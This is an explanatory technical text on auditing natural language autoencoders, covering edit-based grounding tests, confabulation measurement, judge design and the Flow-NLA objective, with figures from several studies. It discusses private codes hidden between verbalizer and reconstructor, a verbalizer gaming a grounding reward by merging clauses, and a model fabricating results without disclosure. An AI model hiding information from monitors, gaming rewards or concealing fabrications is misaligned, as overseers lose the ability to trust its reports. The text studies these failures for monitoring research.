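A tester who has no concept reader can edit the explanation instead, because the reconstructor accepts any text. The tester changes the wording about the concept, reconstructs the activation from the edited text and checks whether the result is further from $h$ than before. If changing "physician" to "lawyer" makes the reconstruction worse, the reconstruction depended on "physician". This test needs no probe or labelled texts, but it measures the error of the whole vector, so it can't show by itself that $\hat h$ contains the concept "doctor".

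### What each kind of edit isolates

Suppose the explanation of a doctor's activation includes the phrase "a physician on a ward round is checking the maximum dose". The tester can edit it in four ways:

| Edit | Edited phrase | What a worse reconstruction reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "checking the maximum dose on a ward round" | Everything the deleted words contributed |
| Replacement | "a lawyer on a ward round is checking the maximum dose" | The difference between a physician and a lawyer |
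| Masking | "a ___ on a ward round is checking the maximum dose" | The contribution of the masked word, at about the same length |
| Paraphrase | "a doctor doing rounds wants to know the highest dose allowed" | The exact wording, since the meaning is the same |

Deletion removes more than the concept being tested. The word "physician", for example, also suggests medicine and a professional setting, so the reconstruction may get worse because it has become less medical in general.

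Replacing a claim with a false alternative, or flipping it, comes closest to testing a single fact, because it keeps the grammar, the length and most of the general meaning. But the result depends on the alternative. Dingeto measured this in a version of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that had extra training to keep certain words easy to decode. Replacing a true word in an explanation with a random word that wasn't in the source text lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, while the least damaging replacement lowered it by 0.022. A tester should therefore choose the alternatives before seeing any scores, and include both close ones, such as "nurse", and distant ones, such as "lawyer".

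Masking replaces a claim's words with a neutral filler, so no alternative has to be written. When Dingeto compared masking with flipping on a released NLA, masking separated the claims that mattered under flipping from the rest with an AUC of 0.997. Masking is an easier substitute for flipping, but it can't show whether a false value would have produced an equally good reconstruction.

Paraphrase serves as a control. If rewording the phrase without changing its meaning worsens reconstruction as much as changing the physician to a lawyer, the effect may only reflect the reconstructor's sensitivity to unfamiliar wording.

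### The grounding score

Dingeto turns the flip test into a number. The starting point is the cosine between $\hat h$ and $h$, measured after subtracting the average activation. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. The normalized score is then

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with only claim $c$ flipped, the claim's grounding is the drop in the score:

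$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if this drop is larger than a chosen threshold $\tau$.

Suppose the floor is 0.50 and flipping "physician" lowers the cosine from 0.92 to 0.90. The score falls from $0.42/0.50 = 0.84$ to $0.40/0.50 = 0.80$, so the grounding is 0.04. The claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

Dingeto's measured floor was −0.001, because subtracting the average activation had already removed what unrelated activations have in common. With that floor, the same fall in cosine would lower the score by just under 0.02, and the claim would fail both thresholds.

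A grounded claim can be false. In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation placed her at a market with a mirror. Replacing her name, which was correct, lowered the reconstruction score by 0.01, while replacing "market" lowered it by 0.10. The reconstructor had learned to rely on the false word, as happens with a private code.

### An audit of 1,517 claims

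Dingeto applied the test to the released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out as salient. Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model, wrote the flips. The unedited explanations reconstructed their activations well, with an average score of 0.84, but few of their claims were grounded:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Share of claims grounded | 95% interval | Approximate number |
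|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% | 64 |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% | 32 |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% | 24 |

Noise probably explains very little of this, because 95% of the flips that carried no grounding signal changed the score by 0.017 or less, which is below the lowest threshold. Some of the grounded claims also mattered a lot, since 24 of the 64 that passed at 0.02 also passed at 0.10.

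Dingeto calls the result a lower bound because the reconstruction score responds weakly even to information that the activation certainly contains. In one control, Dingeto appended candidate statements to the explanation and ranked them by score. This ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

If the flip test were equally insensitive, the real share of grounded claims would be about $4.2\%/0.28 = 15\%$. This estimate is rough because the control used a different edit and tested topics, which are probably easier to detect than specific facts. Still, the audit doesn't prove that 96% of the claims contributed nothing.

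### Why the score misses small facts

Some of the low sensitivity comes from geometry. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect, and flipping one claim moves it sideways by a fraction $f$ of its length. The cosine then falls from 1 to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+f^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{f^2}{2}$$

With a floor near zero, the claim is grounded only if $f$ is larger than about $\sqrt{2\tau}$. The flip has to move the reconstruction by 20% of its length to pass a threshold of 0.02, by 32% to pass 0.05, and by 45% to pass 0.10. Flipping a fact that accounts for a tenth of the length lowers the score by only 0.005, so the fact would count as ungrounded even though the round trip preserved it perfectly.

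Real reconstructions already have errors, and these hide small changes too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured the angles for a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The reconstruction was typically 22 degrees away from the original activation, and changing one token of the explanation moved it by 1.6 degrees. This movement was almost perpendicular to the existing error. For angles this small, the two combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle:

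$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error therefore grows by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase the paper reports for explanations with one false claim. Substituting the explanation of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. By the paper's estimate, an edit would have to corrupt about 62 tokens to move the reconstruction by as much as its original error.

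How far $\hat h$ moves is therefore worth recording along with how much its error grows. A movement of 1.6 degrees is much easier to detect than a 0.06-degree increase in error, and it shows that the reconstructor responded to the edit, but not whether the original wording had brought $\hat h$ closer to $h$. A tester who has a concept reader can also check whether $\hat h$ moved along the concept's direction.

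### Deleting true and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a deletion test on the Opus 4.6 NLA. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from explanations of pretraining-like text and judged whether the text supported each one. The researchers then deleted the claims one at a time and measured the change in squared error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends held on average but were noisy within individual texts, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak verifier of single claims.

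Šekrst and Geld argue that the test measures how close a claim is to the activation, and that true claims score higher only because they tend to be the closest. If the score measured truth, they say, a false claim would lower it by the same amount whether or not the claim was related to the text.

The difference between related and unrelated false claims fits their view, but many false claims are partly true. One explanation in the Anthropic study included the false claim that a text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but didn't name that one. Deleting the claim removes the correct subject along with the invented title. The reconstruction could get worse because it lost the correct subject, and the result would then reflect the part of the claim that was true.

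The type of claim may also explain some of the gap between true and false claims. In the same study, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. If themes also matter more to the reconstruction, deleting true claims will worsen it more on average, even if the accuracy of a detail has no effect. Comparing true and false claims of the same length and level of detail would help isolate the effect of truth.

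The results of the deletion test and Dingeto's audit can both be right, because Anthropic compared averages and Dingeto counted claims above a threshold. Suppose that editing a true claim lowers the score by 0.008 on average, and editing a false one lowers it by 0.003. With enough claims, the difference between the averages would be clear, yet hardly any claim would pass a threshold of 0.02.

The edits also differ. Deleting the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* removes a reference to Korean history, whereas replacing it with another Korean chronicle keeps that reference. The deletion test also included broad themes, while Dingeto audited only specific claims. All these differences would make the effects larger in Anthropic's test.

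The choice of measure probably matters less. For vectors of length 1, the increase in squared error is twice the fall in cosine similarity. Dingeto's score also subtracts the average activation and rescales the result, which changes the size of the effects more than their direction.

The target models are harder to compare. Opus 4.6 is a frontier model, and its activations may contain more detail than those of Qwen2.5-7B, or its NLA may preserve detail better. Running both kinds of edit on the same explanations would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

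Some evidence suggests that the same NLA can have both a weak average effect and a low rate of grounding. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the original explanation won 60% of the time against versions with one false claim, which was not clearly above chance. But it won only 48.0–50.9% of the time against six kinds of one-word swap that didn't necessarily make a claim false. The reconstructor of this Qwen NLA therefore seems to work slightly better with the original claim, even though the average change in error is tiny.

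### Rewriting the whole explanation

An explanation could also carry information in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, such as the order of its points or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting whole explanations without changing their meaning. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

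Two further rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The drops may have grown later in training. The researchers don't consider them clear evidence of a hidden code, because both rewrites remove information. Condensing obviously does, but the drop from removing contradictions is more surprising, since contradictory claims can't all be correct. One possible reason is that several wrong guesses still narrow down the activation. For example, three invented Korean names would still suggest a Korean text.

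The results make it unlikely that most of the information is in the order of the bullet points, the exact phrasing or the English spelling, because the rewrites would have destroyed that information. They can't rule out a code that uses the meaning of false statements. If a verbalizer wrote "mouse" whenever an activation contained "rabbit", the French version would contain "souris", and a reconstructor that can process French could still decode it as "rabbit". Detecting such a code requires an independent reconstructor. A code for one rare concept could also go unnoticed, since it would barely affect FVE.

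Dingeto ran a wider set of rewrites on the Qwen2.5-7B NLA:

| Change to the explanation | Score $\tilde r$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Masking the content words, such as nouns and verbs, removes almost all of the score. Masking function words, such as "the" and "of", lowers it much less, so the masks themselves aren't the main cause. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the general meaning. This agrees with the audit, in which changing an individual fact usually had little effect on the score.

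The paraphrase still lowered the score by 0.09, more than nearly all the flips did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found the same pattern. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as making one claim false. In one case, the false version only changed "trademark" to "copyright", while the paraphrase changed four words. The reconstructor evidently responds to how much of the wording changes, so a drop after a flip is hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop after an edit of the same size that keeps every claim true.

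The same paper used another model to paraphrase 60 explanations. It measured how much each paraphrase worsened reconstruction, as a percentage of the damage from substituting another activation's explanation. The median was 2.1%, but for 5% of the paraphrases the figure was above 25%. A judge model had confirmed that these kept the original meaning, and reading the paraphrases didn't reveal which ones would do this much damage. A low median can therefore hide a few explanations that depend heavily on exact wording. The paraphrasing model was related to the NLA's base model, so the two may share conventions that a human reader doesn't.

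Shuffling individual words damaged the reconstruction about seven times as much as paraphrasing in that study, and about six times as much in Dingeto's. The paper infers that any convention between the two halves of the NLA concerns word order. But word order also affects ordinary meaning, such as who lent a book to whom, so shuffling words would damage the reconstruction even without a private convention. This makes it a much less specific test than shuffling whole bullet points.

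### When the edit is at fault

A change in length or format can lower the score even if no information is lost. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original input text instead of the explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27, even though the input contains every fact that an explanation could correctly report about it. Dingeto attributes part of this gap, though not most of it, to the reconstructor being specialised for text that looks like an explanation. A deletion that leaves a broken sentence could have a similar but smaller effect, which is another reason to compare a deletion with the removal of an equal number of unrelated words.

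Edits that change several claims at once can be even more misleading. Dingeto compared two models as editors and found that one made valid edits 99.3% of the time and the other 68.4%. Most of the invalid edits rewrote material around the target claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common. Dingeto withdrew some earlier results after finding that such edits had contaminated roughly a third of the labels.

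Training an NLA to increase grounding can exploit the same weakness. Dingeto tried two methods that rewarded the verbalizer for clauses when altering them made the reconstruction worse. The reward rose, but the share of individual claims that the separate audit found grounded at a threshold of 0.02 hardly changed, from 4.2% before training to 4.6% with one method and 4.2% with the other. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, so each clause contained more. Testers can guard against this by splitting compound sentences into single claims before editing them.

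The opposite fault is an edit that changes the words but not the claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* instructed a model to falsify exactly one claim, but a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the results. Changing "hypertension" to "hypercholesterolemia" made a claim false, but changing "benefits" to "advantages" didn't. An audit that counts these failed edits as valid flips will underestimate grounding, perhaps by half.

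Choosing replacement words automatically is also difficult. The paper first used the verbalizer's highest-ranked alternatives, but the verbalizer gave some of them almost no probability, and the more plausible ones could also be true. Words taken from other explanations could make the sentence ungrammatical, so the paper matched their part of speech to the original word's. It then excluded words that appeared in the conversation or were too similar to the original. Even with these filters, a new word might not make the claim false, so a judge or a person still has to read the edited sentence.

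Redundancy can hide a concept's effect even when every edit is valid. For example, "rabbit" appears about a dozen times across all five snippets of the explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited to steer Opus 4.6. Deleting one mention would leave the reconstructor many others to use.

A tester can measure redundancy by editing the mentions both separately and together. If $A$ and $B$ are two mentions of the doctor, the quantity to calculate is

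$$\Delta\tilde r(A, B) - \Delta\tilde r(A) - \Delta\tilde r(B)$$

Suppose that deleting either mention lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83, but deleting both lowers it to 0.78. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by $0.06 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.04$. At a threshold of 0.02, neither mention is grounded by itself, but the two together are. Indirect clues, such as a prescribing decision, can have the same effect.

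Flipping just one of several mentions also makes the edited text contradict itself. Some explanations contradict themselves before anyone edits them. Lek and colleagues quote one about a person whose stage name is Jonn Hart, in which the verbalizer gives three wrong real names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Flipping one would leave the other two in place, so a fair test of the claim about his name has to change all three together.

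## Stated concepts that the source text does not support

The survival rate doesn't show when a verbalizer states a concept that was never in the activation. A verbalizer that wrote "the user is a doctor" in every explanation would have a perfect survival rate for that concept, however often the statement was wrong.

The tester therefore also needs $f$, the share of activations without the concept whose explanations state it anyway. Let $r$ be the same share for activations with the concept, and let $\pi$ be the share of all activations that contain it. The chance that a stated concept is really in the activation is then

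$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{stated}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the made-up example with 200 doctors, 110 explanations stated the concept, so $r = 0.55$. Suppose $f = 0.05$. With the same verbalizer, 73% of the statements are right if one activation in five contains the concept, but only 10% are right if one in a hundred does.

Measuring $f$ requires activations that are known to lack the concept. Bazzani and Mossing got a figure of this kind using tasks that Qwen3-8B couldn't complete, where it made up a result without disclosing it. A judge model scored whether each explanation indicated that something had been made up. About 1% of explanations did so on transcripts where nothing had been. Most studies of false statements lack this control and compare the explanation with the source text, which is everything the target model had read when it produced the activation.

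### Sorting claims by their support in the source

A judge model splits the explanation into atomic claims, each asserting one thing, and then compares each claim with the source. Lek and colleagues have the judge mark a claim as supported if the source states or entails it, contradicted if the source is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise. The judge has to quote the source to mark a claim as supported or contradicted.

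*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text reports that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. The text supports the claim "an award ceremony was held", though that claim leaves out almost everything. It contradicts a claim that gives a different date. A claim that the ceremony ran late would be unsupported, because the text doesn't mention it.

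The share of false claims depends on how the judge splits the text. If an explanation guesses three wrong names for one person, the judge may count one mistake or three. Lek and colleagues therefore report both assertion risk, which is the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and token coverage, which is the share of the explanation's tokens that those claims take up.

Judges also make mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe theirs as generally reliable but say it sometimes miscategorises claims. When a claim needs evidence, "unsupported" is the only verdict in Lek and colleagues' scheme that doesn't require a quotation, so a judge that overlooks the relevant passage will probably choose it. The correction for concept readers also applies here. Suppose a judge flags every false claim but also a fifth of the supported ones. An observed assertion risk of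 93% then corresponds to a true risk of about 91%, and an observed 76% to about 70%. A strict judge alone therefore can't explain rates this high, but it could easily produce a difference of a few points between two NLAs.

Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. Bazzani and Mossing count only claims about the text that the judge could grade as correct or incorrect. In the initialization study that trained an NLA on false summaries, the judge's instructions were to give partial credit leniently and to skip claims it couldn't settle.

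### An unsupported claim can still describe the activation

The rabbit couplet shows why the source text is an imperfect standard. At the line break, the explanation gave the final token as "rabbit", a word that wasn't in the text. A judge checking this claim against the source would have to call it contradicted. Yet the steering experiment suggests that the model was already planning to end the next line with that word. The claim was therefore probably right about the activation, except that it presented a planned word as one already in the text.

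Inferences about a writer raise the same problem. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal an essay writer's native language, using only essays that neither stated nor directly implied it. A correct claim that the writer's first language is Thai would therefore probably count as unsupported, even though the model had inferred it from the writer's English.

Lek and colleagues leave out predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation. Bazzani and Mossing also put both in separate categories when they measure accuracy. For a training reward, they had the judge check predictions against four continuations of up to 40 tokens each. That check is fairer to a claim like "the verse will end on rabbit", but it can't test whether the model has inferred something it never writes down.

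The confabulation reported in these studies is therefore a mismatch between the explanation and the source text. Showing that a stated concept was absent from the activation requires applying a concept reader to $h$.

### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims by specificity into themes (such as "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records"), entities (such as a historical figure named Jungjong) and details (such as an alleged quotation). According to the initialization study, the text supported 64% of the themes, 28% of the entities and 24% of the details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

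Some of this gap is inevitable, because a vague claim is easier to get right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures how informative a claim is by the negative logarithm of the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them, so it scores zero. If one text in 20 is about medicine, a blind guess of that topic would be right 5% of the time, and a 64% success rate would be about 13 times better. If one text in 10,000 mentions a particular hospital, a blind guess of that hospital would be right 0.01% of the time, and a 24% success rate would be about 2,400 times better. A verbalizer that gets a quarter of its details right is clearly getting specific information from the activation, but most of the details it states are wrong.

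Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations also contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Random errors could explain this, since the same false detail, such as a made-up hospital, is unlikely to appear twice by chance. Repetition is less useful for detecting systematic errors, such as a verbalizer always replacing "nurse" with "doctor". Themes probably also recur more often than details, so recurring claims may be true more often partly because they are vaguer.

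A real concept can also appear at only one position. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths before giving them to the NLA. Explanations of models trained to keep a secret word mention the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows made it steadily harder to recover. For made-up results, wider windows helped until they extended past the invented passage, because any activation within the passage was about equally likely to reveal the invention. Repetition is therefore good evidence for a concept, but a lack of repetition is only weak evidence against one that the model might represent briefly.

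### Testing usefulness, truth and writing separately

An explanation can be useful and false, or true and badly written. Lek and colleagues separate these qualities by giving three judges different information:

- The utility judge sees the explanation and a question with a list of possible answers.
- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the source text.
- The writing judge sees only the explanation, and marks unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

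The utility judge can't consult the source, so it has to rely on the explanation. It answers 1,344 questions about properties of the source, such as topic, tense and sentiment. For each of 500 documents, it also picks the true 32-token continuation from ten candidates, and in 248 conversations it predicts whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. All three judges are the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with different prompts, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

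Lek and colleagues applied this design to four NLAs that Anthropic had released:

| Target model | Source properties identified | Right continuation chosen | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

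A reader of the Qwen explanations can nearly always identify what comes next, but the source supports only about one in 14 of the assessed claims. The high assertion risk doesn't seem to be specific to this judge or these texts. The initialization study used a separately trained NLA for the same model, a different judge and ordinary web pages, and found that 7.6% of claims were true, close to the 7.4% implied here.

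However, the continuation test is easier than its scores make it seem. Choosing one of ten continuations takes only about 3.3 bits, and if the other nine are about different subjects, the theme alone will usually be enough. The explanations also contain predictions, which probably help a lot in choosing a continuation but don't count towards assertion risk, so the two scores depend partly on different sentences.

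### How false wording can carry useful information

The explanation that invents three names for Jonn Hart shows how the scores can diverge. The source gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer also wrote that the final clause gives the person's actual full name and that a full stop or a continuation should follow.

Someone with only this explanation would know that the text is about a person, that it has just given their real name, and that the sentence may be over. They could answer many questions about the source and reject most wrong continuations. The source-support judge correctly marks the names as contradicted, and the writing judge correctly marks them as inconsistent with each other.

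The invented names may even help the reconstructor. A made-up full name could move $\hat h$ towards the activations that follow a full name, and one of the invented surnames, "Gellell", ends much like "Grizzell". Replacing the names with "a name" would make the explanation more truthful but might make the reconstruction worse, in which case training would favour the invented names. With joint training, the reconstructor can also learn to rely on particular false wording, as Dingeto found in synthetic stories.

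The result of a survival test depends on which concept is tested. "The text has just given a person's real name" could easily survive here, but "The person is called Di'Jonn Grizzell" fails at the statement step, even if a concept reader finds the name in $h$.

### Does training make explanations less truthful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Lek and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their reruns, an index of confabulation and writing defects rose along with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The index is

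$$I(t) = \frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

where $R$ is assertion risk, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start.

Most of the index's rise seems to come from writing defects. Late in training, assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, a relative increase of at most about a sixth. Writing defects had risen by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to around 1.5, a relative increase of roughly three quarters or more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily.

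The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because FVE and the index both rise over a training run, and any two quantities that rise together over time will be highly correlated. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must involve more confabulation.

A rise of up to 11 points is still unexplained. The initialization study also found that explanations became less truthful during training, although it used summaries by Claude for the warm start and Lek and colleagues used summaries by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The choice of summariser therefore probably isn't the main cause. Noise in Anthropic's judge is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If a judge got 10% of both true and false claims wrong, it would still measure an 11-point rise as about 9 points.

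The more likely causes are the target models and the training method. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the explanations from Claude models as much better than those from open models. It suggests this may be because Claude is more capable and because Anthropic trained the Claude NLAs with a different, unpublished reinforcement learning algorithm. But small open models don't all behave the same way. Bazzani and Mossing report that every evaluation of their Qwen3-8B NLAs, apparently including claim accuracy, improved over the first 100 training steps. Nobody seems to have run the same judge on successive checkpoints of both a Claude NLA and an open one, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

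### Rewarding true claims directly

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy and added this score to the verbalizer's reconstruction reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became less common, but mainly because the explanations became vague and hedged.

One source text describes a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation mentioned UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The second explanation is more accurate, but it would fit thousands of other texts. The judge's instructions were meant to prevent this by giving almost no credit for true but uninformative statements.

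Applying the reward only for 50 steps at the end of training worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The one clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, plausibly because an injected concept isn't in the source text, so the judge would mark a correct report of it as made up. If so, training against the source text could also train a verbalizer to omit what the model has inferred.

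Zhao and colleagues trained a verbalizer without a reconstructor to write out the source text. They rewarded it for preserving the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gist score rose from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62. But the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%. As with vagueness, rewarding accuracy can damage a quality that the reward doesn't measure.

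### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead of adding a reward for truth. Flow-NLA is meant to reward information that leaves the average of the compatible activations unchanged, which ordinary reconstruction misses. Its reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what the noise was. The noisy copy is

$$x_t = a_t x + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

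where $x$ is the activation after a fixed rescaling and $\epsilon$ is random noise. An explanation earns a higher reward if it helps to remove the noise.

The example with four directions shows why this helps. Suppose the true activation points right, $(1,0)$, and the noisy activation, divided by $a_t$, is $(0.55, 0.5)$. That point is almost as close to "up" as to "right". With noise at 0.6 times the strength of the signal, the best estimate without an explanation is about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up" and moves the best estimate to $(0.91, 0)$, which reduces the error to 0.008.

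The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac12 \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared units, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The middle noise levels matter most, because with almost no noise the reconstructor can recover the answer from the noisy copy, and with almost no signal the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. Over the whole range, "horizontal" improves the expected reward by about $\log 2$, the information gained by narrowing four equally likely options to two.

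The next table compares ordinary NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models. In each pair, the ordinary NLA comes first.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Writing defects | Right continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 97.6% → 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 96.2% → 96.2% |
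| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 96.0% → 95.4% |

Confabulation and writing defects fell for all three models, and readers could identify the continuation and the properties of the source about as well as before. Predictions of the target model's behaviour got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Explanations for Qwen and Gemma distinguished similar texts slightly less well.

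This is an improvement, but 61–73% of the assessed claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, because it measures how well the text predicts the activation, not whether the source supports it. The theory explains why Flow-NLA can reward more information, but not why the explanations should become more truthful. The verbalizer may depend less on inventing specific details because it has more ways to earn reward. Alternatively, the new reward may simply move the verbalizer less far from its warm start, when it was confabulating less. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in providers and inference limit how much of the result they can attribute to the new objective.

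### Reading a single stated concept

Suppose an explanation claims that the user is an anaesthetist at a hospital in Leeds. The results for themes and details support reading this mainly as "the user works in medicine" and treating the speciality and the city as guesses. If the conversation mentions a hospital in York, Leeds is wrong as a claim about the text, but the medical theme may still be right. If the claim could be a prediction, the tester should compare it with what the model goes on to write before calling it false.

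If the conversation doesn't resolve the question, the tester can sample more explanations of the same activation and its neighbours, and count how many mention an anaesthetist. The tester should compare this count with one from similar medical conversations in which the user isn't an anaesthetist. With the rates from the start of this section, a single mention multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 11, which raises a probability of 1% to only 10%. A second mention multiplies the odds by less than 11, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer wrote both explanations.

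A concept that appears only once, at a position such as the start of the assistant's turn, may still be worth following up if it is important enough. More explanations from the same verbalizer won't add much, so the next step is to run a concept reader on that activation.

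## Finding out where a concept was lost

When the judge finds no mention of a doctor in an explanation of a doctor's activation, the activation may lack the concept, the verbalizer may have left it out, or the judge may not have recognized the wording. A survival test gives three yes-or-no answers for each explanation, which together narrow down the cause.

| In $h$ | In $z$ | In $\hat h$ | Likely causes | Next check |
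|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The concept survived | Repeat the test with near misses, such as nurses |
| Yes | Yes | No | Said but not rebuilt, or a threshold that doesn't suit $\hat h$ | Reset the threshold, then try an independent reconstructor |
| Yes | No | Yes | Context that implies the concept, a correlated concept, or a private code | Give the text to a blind reader and an independent reconstructor |
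| Yes | No | No | Stored but unsaid, or a false alarm on $h$ | Run a second concept reader on $h$, then sample more explanations |
| No | Yes | Yes | The verbalizer added the concept and the reconstructor encoded it, or the reader missed it in $h$ | Run a second reader on $h$, then see what the text alone suggests |
| No | Yes | No | The verbalizer added the concept and the reconstructor made little use of it | Count the same claim in explanations of similar texts |
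| No | No | Yes | The reconstructor filled in a concept that usually accompanies the text | Score reconstructions from near misses |
| No | No | No | Not stored at this layer or position, or not relevant to the text | If the text supports the concept, try other layers and positions |

Measurement errors are the easiest cause to rule out. A wrong answer about $h$ moves a case from one half of the table to the other. If $h$ contains a doctor but the reader misses it, and the explanation correctly mentions one, the tester will wrongly conclude that the verbalizer invented it. A second reader, trained on different texts, would catch many of these errors.

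The last row needs follow-up when the source text clearly supports the concept, because the model may represent it at another layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA whose verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at once. It was better than the ordinary NLA at revealing secret words that are easier to find in earlier layers.

This design complicates a survival test because the reconstructor still predicts only layer 24. If a concept is in layer 12 but not in layer 24, a correct mention of it will look like something the verbalizer made up and the reconstructor did not use. So the tester has to run a concept reader on every layer that the verbalizer receives.

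### A worked audit

Suppose a tester audits the concept "the user is a doctor" on 1,000 activations, each with one explanation. The figures in this audit are invented.

| | Stated and recovered | Stated only | Recovered only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in $h$ | 180 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 400 |
| Concept not in $h$ | 30 | 30 | 20 | 520 | 600 |

These counts give the following rates:

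| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | (180 + 40) / 400 | 55% | 50–60% |
| Recovery | (180 + 60) / 400 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Survival | 180 / 400 | 45% | 40–50% |
| Recovery of stated concepts | 180 / (180 + 40) | 82% | 76–86% |
| False statement | (30 + 30) / 600 | 10% | 8–13% |
| False recovery | (30 + 20) / 600 | 8% | 6–11% |

Most of the loss happens when the verbalizer writes the text. It left the doctor out of 180 explanations, while the reconstructor failed on only 40 of the 220 that mentioned the doctor. Improving the reconstructor could raise the survival rate to 55% at most.

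The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, and they treat every activation as an independent observation. If the 400 activations come from 100 conversations, with four from each, the real uncertainty is larger. When results from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (4 - 1) \times 0.5 = 2.5$$

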